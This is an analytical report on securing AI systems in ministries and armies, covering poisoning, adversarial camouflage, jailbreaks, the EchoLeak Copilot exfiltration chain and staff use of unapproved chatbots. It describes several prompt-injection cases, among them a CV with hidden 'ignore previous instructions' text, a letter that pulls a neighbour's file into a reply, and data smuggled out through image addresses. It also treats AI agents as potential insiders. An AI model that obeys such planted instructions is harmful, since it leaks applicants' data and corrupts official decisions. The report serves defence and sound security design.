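# Organisational and human factors in securing AI systems in public agencies and armed forces

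## What does it mean to secure an AI system in a ministry or an army?

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to make them fail, use them for their own purposes or extract information from them. Public agencies and armed forces now use AI to draft letters, write software, answer questions from the public, sift intelligence and identify possible targets. Much of this protection is technical. The rest depends on what the institution decides: which tasks it gives the system, who buys it, who may use it and with what data, who reviews the results, and who has the authority to switch it off.

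An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "tank" or a question into a paragraph. An AI system is the model together with its data, software, permissions, users and procedures. The same language model can sit behind a city's public information page and inside a ministry's mail software. Fooling it on the information page produces a silly answer, while fooling it in the mail software may expose the minister's correspondence. A security officer therefore cannot judge how much is at stake by testing the model alone.

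Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that machine-learning research mostly deals with models, while European law regulates systems. They list the databases, sensors, interfaces and network links that surround a model and conclude that each component needs its own assessment. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "system" more broadly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, where the term can include the whole organisation in which people build and use the technology.

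Systems also differ in how much they do on their own. A decision-support system recommends a judgement or action, which a person may accept or reject. An agent produces text but also takes actions itself, such as sending mail or changing records.

### Attack and error

Security, in the strict sense, means protecting a system against an adversary. Reliability means that the system works when nobody is trying to break it, and many public systems fail that simpler test. New York City's online chatbot, which was meant to explain to businesses the laws they had to follow, failed without any attacker. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the researcher Aiha Nguyen described how the chatbot gave out wrong information that put employees and renters at risk of having their rights violated.

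Specialists usually distinguish accidental failures from deliberate attacks. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks. The EU's AI Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental causes of failure and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate ones. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both together, and Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's distinction artificial.

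In daily use, an attack is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. Suppose the image model on a reconnaissance drone fails to detect a vehicle at the edge of a wood. The enemy may have covered the vehicle in a pattern that prevents detection, or the training images may have contained few vehicles in that kind of light, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift. Either way, the operator sees what looks like an empty patch of forest. Nolte and colleagues write that such deliberate alterations are often difficult, and sometimes impossible, for a human overseer to detect.

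The right response, however, depends on the cause. After an accident, the model needs better training images, whereas after an attack the unit has to warn other units and search for whoever knows the model's weak spots. A unit that cannot tell which has happened may well assume an accident, which is easier to deal with. Frequent accidental errors also make an attack harder to notice, because one more wrong answer does not seem unusual. Evidence about ordinary errors is therefore relevant to security, and the same error reports, logs and reviews have to help with both accidents and attacks.

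### The main kinds of attack and leakage

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* (Kerschbaum and Dachs, The Defence Horizon Journal, 2025) describes a US Army Research Laboratory demonstration in which stickers on vehicles kept AI systems from recognising them as military targets, in both urban and forest settings. It also cites wargame simulations by Yuwei Chen (2022) in which an altered camouflage pattern lengthened a reconnaissance drone's mission from 6 minutes to more than 30, long enough for the other side to move what the drone was looking for. The simulations do not show how well such a pattern would work with mud, rain and a changing camera angle.

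Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up. Slides by NIST's Vassilev put the share of poisoned data that can induce failures at about 0.001%, or one item in 100,000. Armed forces add to their exposure when they pool data. In *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, an opinion piece for the defence-communications association AFCEA, Morgan Livingston observes that a central store is a valuable target and that sharing models can spread a compromised one. In a civilian office, an attacker might slip a forged circular into the folder that an immigration department's AI assistant searches before it answers.

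In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the AI system reads, so that the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the employer's network adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Ministries are unusually exposed because a large part of their work is reading what strangers send them, such as applications, complaints and tenders.

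In a jailbreak, the user gets the model past its restrictions, typically through the wording of a request. Kerschbaum and Dachs give a military example in which a system shows someone information above their clearance. They add that the user need not have meant any harm. This outcome requires a second failure besides the jailbreak. Somebody must first have made the information available to the model, because a jailbroken model can reveal only what it learned in training or what the surrounding system lets it look up.

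Data can leak through the use of an AI tool without an attacker. A temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet with applicants' personal information to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025, according to the agency's *Public Notification Register*. The spreadsheet came from a housing programme and had more than 12,000 rows. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* reports that 2,031 people were affected. In its statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the agency described the tool as unsecured and unauthorised. It had no evidence that any of the information had become public but could not rule it out. Using AI tools for work without the organisation's authorisation is unapproved AI use, which many writers call shadow AI.

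Finally, model theft can mean copying the file that holds a trained model, or questioning the model enough to build an imitation, which is called model extraction. An opponent with a copy of an army's target-recognition model could privately test camouflage against it until something worked. The theft need not be sophisticated. Livingston quotes a 2020 audit of the US Defense Department's AI work, which found that parts of the department and its contractors had not fully applied standard security controls. Intruders could have used those gaps to steal information about some of the country's most valuable AI technology.

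### How these weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws

An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake in the code. Once someone finds it, a programmer corrects it and the organisation installs the update. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can properly prevent this by defining in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data.

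A language model has no such boundary between the agency's instructions and the stranger's letter. It receives both as one run of text and predicts the next fragment from everything before it. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight. Blocking known phrases is less effective because an attacker can reword. David C concluded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully fixed. The resulting advice is to limit what the system can do, and to reconsider using it at all where the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

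Nolte and colleagues explain that most attacks in the technical literature exploit the normal properties of a model that works as its makers intended, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Recovering from a poisoning attack means gathering and cleaning the data again and retraining the model, and Livingston notes that the cost discourages people from doing this.

Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness is specific to AI if replacing the model with a program that follows rules written by people would remove it. Hidden text in a CV meets this test, because a program that counts years of experience would not obey it. The Australian leak does not, since the same employee could have put the same spreadsheet on any file-sharing site. A good part of AI security is therefore old information security, though staff have a new temptation to break the rules. The weaknesses specific to AI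 leave a risk that no update removes, and somebody in the organisation has to decide whether to accept it.

### The organisation around the system

In large public bodies, an authorising official makes that decision formally and is accountable for the risk. The decision, called an authorisation to operate, is that the system's security risk is acceptable and the system may run on official networks. These terms are American, but other governments have comparable procedures under other names. Such a decision suits a product that stays the same between reviews, but works less well when a supplier replaces the model every few months or staff keep adding documents for it to search.

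In a ministry or an army, the clerk or corporal who notices an odd output may rank several levels below anyone with the power to suspend the system. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the National Academies workshop that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people from raising safety concerns.

Governments also divide information. Classification levels sort it by the damage that disclosure would do, and a clearance entitles a person to see material up to a given level. Need-to-know rules further limit access to people whose task requires the particular document. The United States has an additional category, controlled unclassified information, for material that is not secret but whose handling the government restricts. An AI system that searches many folders can, in one answer, reveal material its user is not allowed to see if its permissions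 are broader than the user's. The same divisions may prevent an analyst who finds that a classified system has been fooled from warning a colleague in another department.

Buyers and users are often different people. A procurement office signs the contract, while soldiers or caseworkers find out how the product behaves when something goes wrong, sometimes with no direct contact with the supplier. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University said at the same workshop that many organisations lack the resources to build AI themselves, and that bought-in systems bring additional security risks. Officers also move to new posts after a few years, and contractors leave sooner, taking with them what they have learned about how the system behaves.

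Most institutions rely on a person to review an AI output or action before it takes effect. The value of this check depends on how the reviewer treats the AI's advice. Reviewers may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an officer working alone is right in 80. If the officer approves all 100 recommendations, the 10 wrong ones take effect, including any that an attacker arranged. If the officer ignores the tool, 20 wrong decisions take effect. A useful officer accepts most of the advice and stops the wrong recommendations, which is much harder than accepting or ignoring everything. It may get harder still as tools improve. At the workshop, David Bates of Harvard, who studies medical safety, expected people to watch AI less closely as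 its accuracy rose.

### The claim that organisation matters as much as technology

Kerschbaum and Dachs conclude from considerations like these that human factors and organisational conditions "can influence AI security just as strongly as purely technical aspects". The online version of their article is undated, but the Austrian volume that prints it as chapter 17, the Theresan Military Academy's *Wartech Nexus* (2025), is dated 30 October 2025.

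They view an AI system as sociotechnical, meaning that people and procedures are working parts of it, so hardening the model against attack is necessary but cannot secure the whole system. They add that threats to AI change quickly, while large command-driven organisations prefer stability and adapt slowly, so an organisation's ability to change becomes part of its defence. They recommend giving the departments responsible for AI all the information they need and the power to respond to new risks directly.

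The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't support the words "just as strongly", which compare two effects that Kerschbaum and Dachs don't measure. Measuring them would require varying the training, reporting lines or review procedures around a system separately from its technical defences, and counting how many attacks succeed each time. Kerschbaum and Dachs instead rely on management theory, earlier literature and examples such as Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield-management platform that soldiers and civilian developers improved in quick rounds. The only effect on a mission that they quantify, the drone's lost minutes, comes from a technical attack. Both also have relevant experience and an interest in the conclusion. Kerschbaum is head of research and Dachs is chief operating officer at Argus-AI, an AI company, and Dachs has spent much of the past decade helping European government agencies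 set up AI expert teams.

Others share this general view. Livingston argued that secure use of machine learning depends on fitting it into existing structures and incentives. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, holds that social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors will shape how AI affects the military balance of power. However, Black is writing about military advantage, and a factor that matters a great deal for advantage may matter less for security.

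### What European law requires

Kerschbaum and Dachs also point to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 obliges the makers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include some used in education, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4, on errors and faults, mentions organisational measures, but paragraph 5, on attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find this odd because other EU cybersecurity rules require both. They see Article 26 as a partial remedy, since it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to follow the supplier's instructions. The Act therefore supports the Austrian article's thesis less than a quick reading suggests.

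These requirements are not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act will mostly not apply to armies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that Article 2(3) excludes systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The limits of this exclusion are disputed because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and a tool that an army shares with the police could fall inside or outside it. Kerschbaum and Dachs recommend Article 15 as a benchmark for purely military systems, but defence ministries don't have to adopt it.

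## How does the choice of task decide what an attacker can do?

A ministry or an army determines much of its own exposure to attack when it chooses a task for a model, whatever the law requires of suppliers. An outsider can hardly reach a model that tidies an official's notes, but can reach the same model just by sending a letter if it answers the ministry's mail.

### Three properties that together allow theft

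*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains when an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. The system must have access to private data, take in text that an outsider can write, and have some way to send information out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, considers it easy to steal data from any system with all three properties. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

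Some of the ways an AI system can send stolen text to an attacker are easy to overlook. Email is an obvious one, but loading an image from the web also works, because the image's address can contain the stolen text. A link can also carry the text if the user clicks it.

Many suppliers sell filters that look for injected instructions but leave all three properties in place. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks. A ministry has to accept letters from anyone, so an attacker can keep trying. If each letter had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 50 letters would give a 92% chance that at least one did. Attackers who learn from their failures do better. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried such attacks on 12 published defences against injection and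 jailbreaks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In a separate competition with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 participants defeated all 12.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's analysis into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

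Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers sabotage as well as theft. Willison welcomed this but soon found a gap. Posting on a discussion forum as simonw (2025), he pointed out that an agent that reads outsiders' text and has the power to change things can do harm even where there is no private data. For example, an agent that books appointments at a passport office could fill every slot for a month without knowing anything confidential. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its work requires.

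### One document assistant, three jobs

A ministry that pays housing grants might use its document assistant only for drafting in the first year. An official types some notes and gets back a letter, and the assistant cannot open files or send mail. An outsider can reach the assistant only through the official, who may paste in a complaint to have it summarised without noticing that it contains hidden instructions. The worst likely result is a misleading draft that the official signs. If the chat window loads images from the web, the hidden instructions could also make the assistant put the official's notes into an image address, which would leak a small amount of data to the attacker. The easiest restriction is a chat window that shows plain text and loads nothing from outside, which users would barely notice.

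A year later the ministry lets the assistant read incoming letters beside the case files, so that it can summarise each claim and propose an answer. Anyone who can post a letter can now give text to a model that also has access to other people's incomes. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white type that asks for details from a neighbour's file. The assistant copies them into the middle of a long draft, and a hurried official sends it. The applicant receives the details even though the assistant still has no connection to mail.

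Another attack on this version works even if the system cannot send data out. The hidden text makes the summary list a missing document as present. This error can be serious because the ministry uses the summary to help decide who gets a grant. Meta counts false information in an answer among the less serious consequences of prompt injection, which may be right for a private mailbox.

The simplest restriction here is to let the assistant open only the file of the person whose letter it is reading. The official has to supply the case number, because an attacker can write somebody else's number in the letter. Applicants who hide instructions in their letters can then extract only what is in their own files, though they can still make the assistant write a false summary. The restriction also prevents the assistant from comparing claims, so it can no longer detect the same builder's invoice in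 ten of them.

In the third year, the assistant sends replies and updates records, and no official reads a letter before the assistant does. A single letter can make it mail out other people's files, mark a claim as approved or change the bank account that receives a grant. Wording that works once may work in every letter that contains it. The worst result is several hundred wrong payments overnight and records that nobody can trust until someone has compared them with a backup.

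Meta works through a similar case, an assistant that manages a person's email, and offers three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but a ministry has to read letters from strangers. It could work without private data, which suits a general enquiry line but not casework. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. For the ministry, the simplest version of this last option is to send replies only to the address already on file and to hold every change to a record as a proposal until an official accepts it. The ministry needs both restrictions, because an assistant free to change addresses could redirect an applicant's post and then reply to the new address. The arrangement also depends on how carefully officials read the proposals, and Meta warns about users who confirm blindly.

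A more expensive design divides the work between two sessions. The first reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed choices, such as the type of request and whether a document is attached. The second acts on the form and never receives the letter. Instructions hidden in the letter therefore cannot reach the second session, but it can still act on a wrong entry in the form.

### EchoLeak and its successors

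Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the company's mail, chat and office programs, combined all three properties in 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on it that researchers at Aim Security devised. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve both this email and internal files, Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server without any click by the employee, who sees at most a broken picture.

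Microsoft had a defence at each step: a filter for injected instructions, a routine that removed outside links, and a list of permitted web domains. Aim's researchers found a way round all of them. They had a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

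EchoLeak showed that such a theft was possible, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Willison lists 14 data-theft flaws of this type between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack and an earlier Copilot. His list casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of a prompt injection turned into actual data theft from a product in use.

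Willison adds that suppliers usually repair these flaws by blocking the specific route through which data leaves, so the model remains as easy for an attacker to instruct as before. Researchers have since found more such flaws in Copilot. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that Microsoft registered on 4 June 2026. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have given an attacker the user's emails, calendar entries and files. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records another data-theft flaw, which Microsoft patched in August.

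A ministry that used Copilot in the spring of 2025 could neither see EchoLeak nor repair it. But it could decide which files Copilot could open, and that would have limited what an attacker could take.

### What a document search can show its user

Material can also reach the wrong reader without an attacker. In a document assistant, a search program typically finds passages that resemble the question and copies them into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The model cannot reliably tell who may read which passage, so the system has to check the reader's access rights during the search, before the text reaches the model.

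This check works only as well as permissions are set. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* explains that Copilot has the same access rights as the person using it. Many offices have granted those rights far too widely, which nobody noticed while files took patience to find. Microsoft gives the example of a site of sensitive personnel documents that is open to the whole organisation. A clerk who would never have browsed to that site can now ask Copilot about a colleague's disciplinary record and get an answer. Microsoft calls this oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

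Armed forces also have poorly protected shared folders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites* covers a possible exposure of US service members' personal and health data through the permissions on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product. This kind of mistake is old, but an AI assistant that searches badly protected sites makes their contents much easier to find by accident. A later privacy memorandum, the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 33-332_DAFGM2026-01* (2026), promises site owners tools to enforce the rules, which leaves enforcement up to them.

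Even correct labels can fail to protect confidential material. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, a coding error in early 2026 made Copilot summarise emails marked confidential in users' draft and sent folders. Microsoft detected the problem on 21 January and began to repair it in early February. The news portal GMX reports that notice of the error also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. The health service said that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed. The harm was therefore small, but the error bypassed both the label and the data-loss rule that customers had set up as a second barrier.

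Classified work adds a harder problem because records that are each unclassified, such as fuel orders, cancelled leave and a port booking, can together reveal a deployment. A person might need a week to collect them, but a search assistant can put them into one paragraph. Permissions on individual files do not prevent this. An agency can keep a separate index for each classification level and need-to-know group, but then the assistant cannot search across them, which may be why the agency bought it.

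### Camouflage and the reconnaissance drone

An enemy can control part of an image model's input by choosing what stands in front of the camera. In Chen's 2022 simulation, for example, altered camouflage lengthened a drone's search from 6 minutes to more than 30. Kerschbaum and Dachs, in *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, place this kind of deception at the start of the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Missing an object at that stage causes delay. If the same model, with the same weakness, chooses targets for a weapon and nobody confirms them, a misreading can direct the weapon at a civilian building.

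Chen's figure comes from a simulated mission and a model that is now at least four years old, so it is best treated as a historical result. A commander with a patrol nearby might also have lost far less time. The US Army's stickers, described earlier, were likewise a demonstration. Neither result gives a failure rate in combat, and an army whose drones had been fooled would have good reason not to publish one. Checking the camera against another kind of sensor is an obvious precaution, but Kerschbaum and Dachs warn that similar tricks extend to radar and infrared images.

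### Agents built by staff, and a pilot that sets classifications

In the ministry example, one office adds powers to one assistant. The US Defense Department has let its staff build their own assistants on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, which handles controlled unclassified information. In July 2026 MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, cited senior officials as saying that there were more than 100,000 task-specific agents and that 1.5 million people had used the platform. That is roughly one agent for every 15 users.

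The number of agents alone is a poor measure of the danger. Christina Dance of the software company Workday told MeriTalk's conference that the department was aiming its agents at paperwork and keeping them away from "the pointy end of the spear". An agent that reformats a leave request is of almost no use to an attacker. The officials' total counts such agents together with any that can read outside mail or alter records. If only one in a hundred combined all three of Meta's properties, that would still be 1,000 agents, each designed by someone whose main job is something else. The proportion could also rise. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said that wider access to the platform's programming interface would soon let people with scripting experience build more advanced automations.

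The usual response to such growth is an inventory of AI uses, which lists what each office does with AI and who is responsible. For security, an entry that gives only the product and its purpose is nearly useless, because "document assistant, drafts correspondence" would fit the housing ministry's tool in all three years. The entry also has to record who can write text that the system reads, what the system can open, and what it can send or change. A central office could not collect this by interviewing the makers of 100,000 agents, but the platform could record it automatically whenever someone connects a data source or a tool. Meta suggests a similar approach, in which tools declare which of the three properties they involve so that the software can block a combination or ask for approval.

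In October 2026 the department gave AI a more consequential task. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memorandum that a small trial of automated classification start within six months. The trial will use ACME, a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If it succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials could make. The department has reasons to want help, as an Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

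Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. Wallin also saw a risk that automation could misclassify material faster, that allies with weaker security could leak material they receive sooner, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from many harmless releases. A tool that labelled 99% of the pages in the whole backlog correctly would still mislabel 1.4 million.

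A classification label also affects other systems, because it determines which people and search assistants may open a document. One wrong label can therefore expose a document in many places. If ACME relies on a language model, a contractor or anyone else who can write in a document might hide text in it to make the model assign a lower level. This is an inference from how language models work, and the Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use. A simple restriction would be to let the tool raise a classification on its own but only propose lowering one. That would give up much of the tool's benefit, because over-classification is a large part of the problem the department wants to fix.

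### Access rules borrowed from personnel security

Governments have long experience of giving access to people who might misuse it. Martin and Mercer (2025) apply that experience to AI in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Paul Martin once ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

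They divide the safeguards into three groups. Before granting access, an employer vets a candidate; for an AI system, this means testing it, examining its training data and checking the supplier's documentation. After granting access, the employer limits what the person can open, monitors behaviour and investigates reports, and these measures carry over to AI systems fairly directly. The third group, which supports the other two, is governance, leadership and security culture. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Martin and Mercer complain that security practitioners mostly do not think about AI and AI experts mostly do not think about insiders.

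The comparison between AI agents and human insiders is weakest on vetting. Vetting a person makes sense because character is fairly stable. An agent can pass every test, then follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a letter, and behave perfectly again with the next letter. Controls that apply after access is granted therefore matter more for agents than for people. Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence on both kinds of insider is flimsy, so their scheme is a sensible list of things to try, but its effect has not been measured.

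Employees who change posts often keep their old access rights and gain new ones, which security staff call privilege creep. An agent can collect rights in the same way each time somebody connects it to another folder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not determine what it may do there, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it acts. In the housing ministry, the assistant would therefore work with the rights of the official handling the case, for that case only, and lose them when the case closes.

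A system's task can also change after approval. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying an AI system's instructions until its behaviour changes, and they note that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original launch. The housing assistant went from harmless to dangerous in two steps, and an office could have presented each as a small improvement to an approved tool. An official who authorised the drafting tool would not have accepted the risk of its changing bank details. A simple safeguard is to require a new decision whenever a change gives the system text from outsiders, private data or a new power to act. Anyone who knows what the system is connected to can apply this rule without understanding the model. The rule would miss rewritten instructions or a replaced model, so the original tests should be repeated after either change.

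All these restrictions have drawbacks. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak included options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, but that Copilot could then miss relevant information. Microsoft rates the effect of closing overshared sites on users as medium, because some users had come to rely on the excess access. Meta concedes that its rule will not easily fit some sought-after uses, such as agents that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Restrictions can also lead people to do the work with other tools. For example, an official whose assistant may no longer compare two case files can still paste both into a public chatbot.

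## Why do staff use unapproved AI tools, and what reduces it?

Officials who paste case files into a public chatbot are usually trying to get through the day's cases. The chatbot is free, opens in a browser and compares two files in seconds. Many offices have no official tool, and where one exists, it may be slow or unable to compare files. The rule against using the public tool is easy to break because pasting text into a web page requires no installation or help from an administrator, and nothing visibly goes wrong afterwards.

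Bello and Hastings (2026) give much the same explanation in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, a review of work on personal AI accounts. They add that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make staff hide experiments they had been running openly. Staff mostly use unapproved tools for ordinary tasks. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of unapproved use in critical infrastructure, lists drafting, summarising, coding and data analysis among the common ones. It also describes Australian surveys in which staff routinely shared sensitive data with public tools.

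### What leaves with a file, and what monitoring can see

When someone uploads a file to a public chatbot, the whole file goes to the supplier's servers, including columns and comments not needed to answer the question. The question goes too, and it can reveal what the office is working on.

The terms of the account determine what the supplier may do with the material. Infostart's *Robbanásszerűen nő az AI-chatbotok adatvédelmi kockázata* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warns that free versions of popular chatbots store what users enter, and that it is unclear how the companies later use it. The authority fears that suppliers will train models on the data and that personal details will then appear in answers to other people. It is uncertain whether this will happen with any single document, but the agency loses control immediately because it can no longer delete the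 supplier's copy on its own.

The Dutch city of Eindhoven checked a sample of its employees' AI use and found that in one month they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents containing personal data to outside AI tools, according to Omroep Brabant's *Waarschuwing voor personeel dat met AI bezig is*. The city notified the regulator, blocked public AI models for all staff and asked OpenAI to delete the data. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. The regulator registered several dozen leaks through workplace chatbots in 2025, but it learns only of leaks that organisations notice and report.

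Data-loss prevention tools can detect such uploads by inspecting what leaves laptops, mail systems and web gateways. They can then warn users, prompt them for a justification or block the transfer. A web gateway can also block listed sites altogether. Both work best when staff use a browser on an office machine.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains where network monitoring fails. Monitoring shows an encrypted connection, often through infrastructure that unrelated services share, and it misses laptops outside the office network. Agents that staff install themselves are harder to spot than chatbots, because plenty of ordinary software also connects to a remote service and runs commands. In a small test on one workstation, two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless program that Canale and Soulis built to resemble an agent. No office system can detect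 an employee photographing the screen with a private phone. A month without alerts is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### What public servants report

Most estimates of the scale of unapproved use come from staff surveys. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* In the seven EU countries they covered, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 55% and 36% in the United Kingdom, 70% and 32% in the United States, and 84% and just over half in South Africa.

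The gap between the two figures suggests a lot of unapproved use but does not measure it, because an employer may permit a public chatbot without adopting one, and staff who have an official tool may still prefer another. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and did not weight the results to match the workforce. A Hoover Institution survey of US civil servants found that only 25% used generative AI for work. Some of the difference between 25% and 70% will come from wording and from the many teachers in the Prolific sample, but people who take paid surveys online probably also use chatbots more than their colleagues do.

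The 2026 *Future of Professionals* report from Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to professionals, found that about 27% of government professionals admitted using AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% across all industries. In Canada, KPMG (2025), which advises governments on adopting AI, found that half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, and that 22% of public organisations had adopted AI. The Public Service Association, a New Zealand trade union, surveyed 900 members. According to the NZ Herald, 94% said they had started using AI on their own initiative, and 58% said nobody had told them what they must not upload to public tools.

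Survey figures on unapproved AI use are more likely to be too low than too high when respondents have to admit breaking a rule. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The study was not limited to government.

The most detailed survey of hidden use in government is Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including India, Brazil, Japan and Germany. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored it. Where organisations gave staff little access to tools and support, 64% of enthusiastic users accessed AI through personal logins and 70% used it without their manager's knowledge. Public First concludes that poor access drives unapproved use.

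That is plausible, but the index cannot establish it. Public First counts the use of workplace tools instead of personal ones towards an organisation's access score, so organisations with a lot of unapproved use tend to score badly by definition. The published summary also gives no matching percentages for enthusiastic users in well-equipped organisations, so readers cannot tell how much difference the tools make.

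Staff also seem to use unapproved tools partly because they don't know the rules. More than 70% of respondents in Esnaashari and colleagues' survey were worried about the security and privacy of AI, so indifference is a poor explanation. But only 8% of the British respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI, published more than a year earlier. In Singapore, where central agencies supply shared tools and practical guidance, 79% of those Public First surveyed said they understood which data they could share, though it is not known whether they also leak less.

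### The exception at the US cyber defence agency

An organisation that blocks public chatbots must decide whom to exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal networks, exempted its acting head. Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reports this from the accounts of four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

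Madhu Gottumukkala took over the agency in May 2025. Three of the officials said he soon asked its information office for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for other employees at the time. All four said he then uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT that summer. None were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", which means the material is sensitive and not for release.

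The officials said that CISA's sensors flagged the uploads in August, and one said there were several warnings in the first week alone. Two said that senior people in the department then led an internal review of possible harm to government security. Gottumukkala also met the agency's chief information officer and its chief lawyer to discuss how to handle such material. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

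Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited. McCarthy said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. The agency still blocked ChatGPT by default. In the passages Politico quotes, McCarthy neither confirmed nor denied the uploads, the alerts or the review.

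The dates in the two accounts are hard to reconcile, since use that ended in mid-July should not set off alerts in August unless the sensors or the people reading them were weeks behind. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* repeats the story, but it relies on Politico's officials and the same CISA statement, so it is not a second source. The anonymous officials may not have been neutral, because Gottumukkala had tried to remove the chief information officer in the week before the article appeared.

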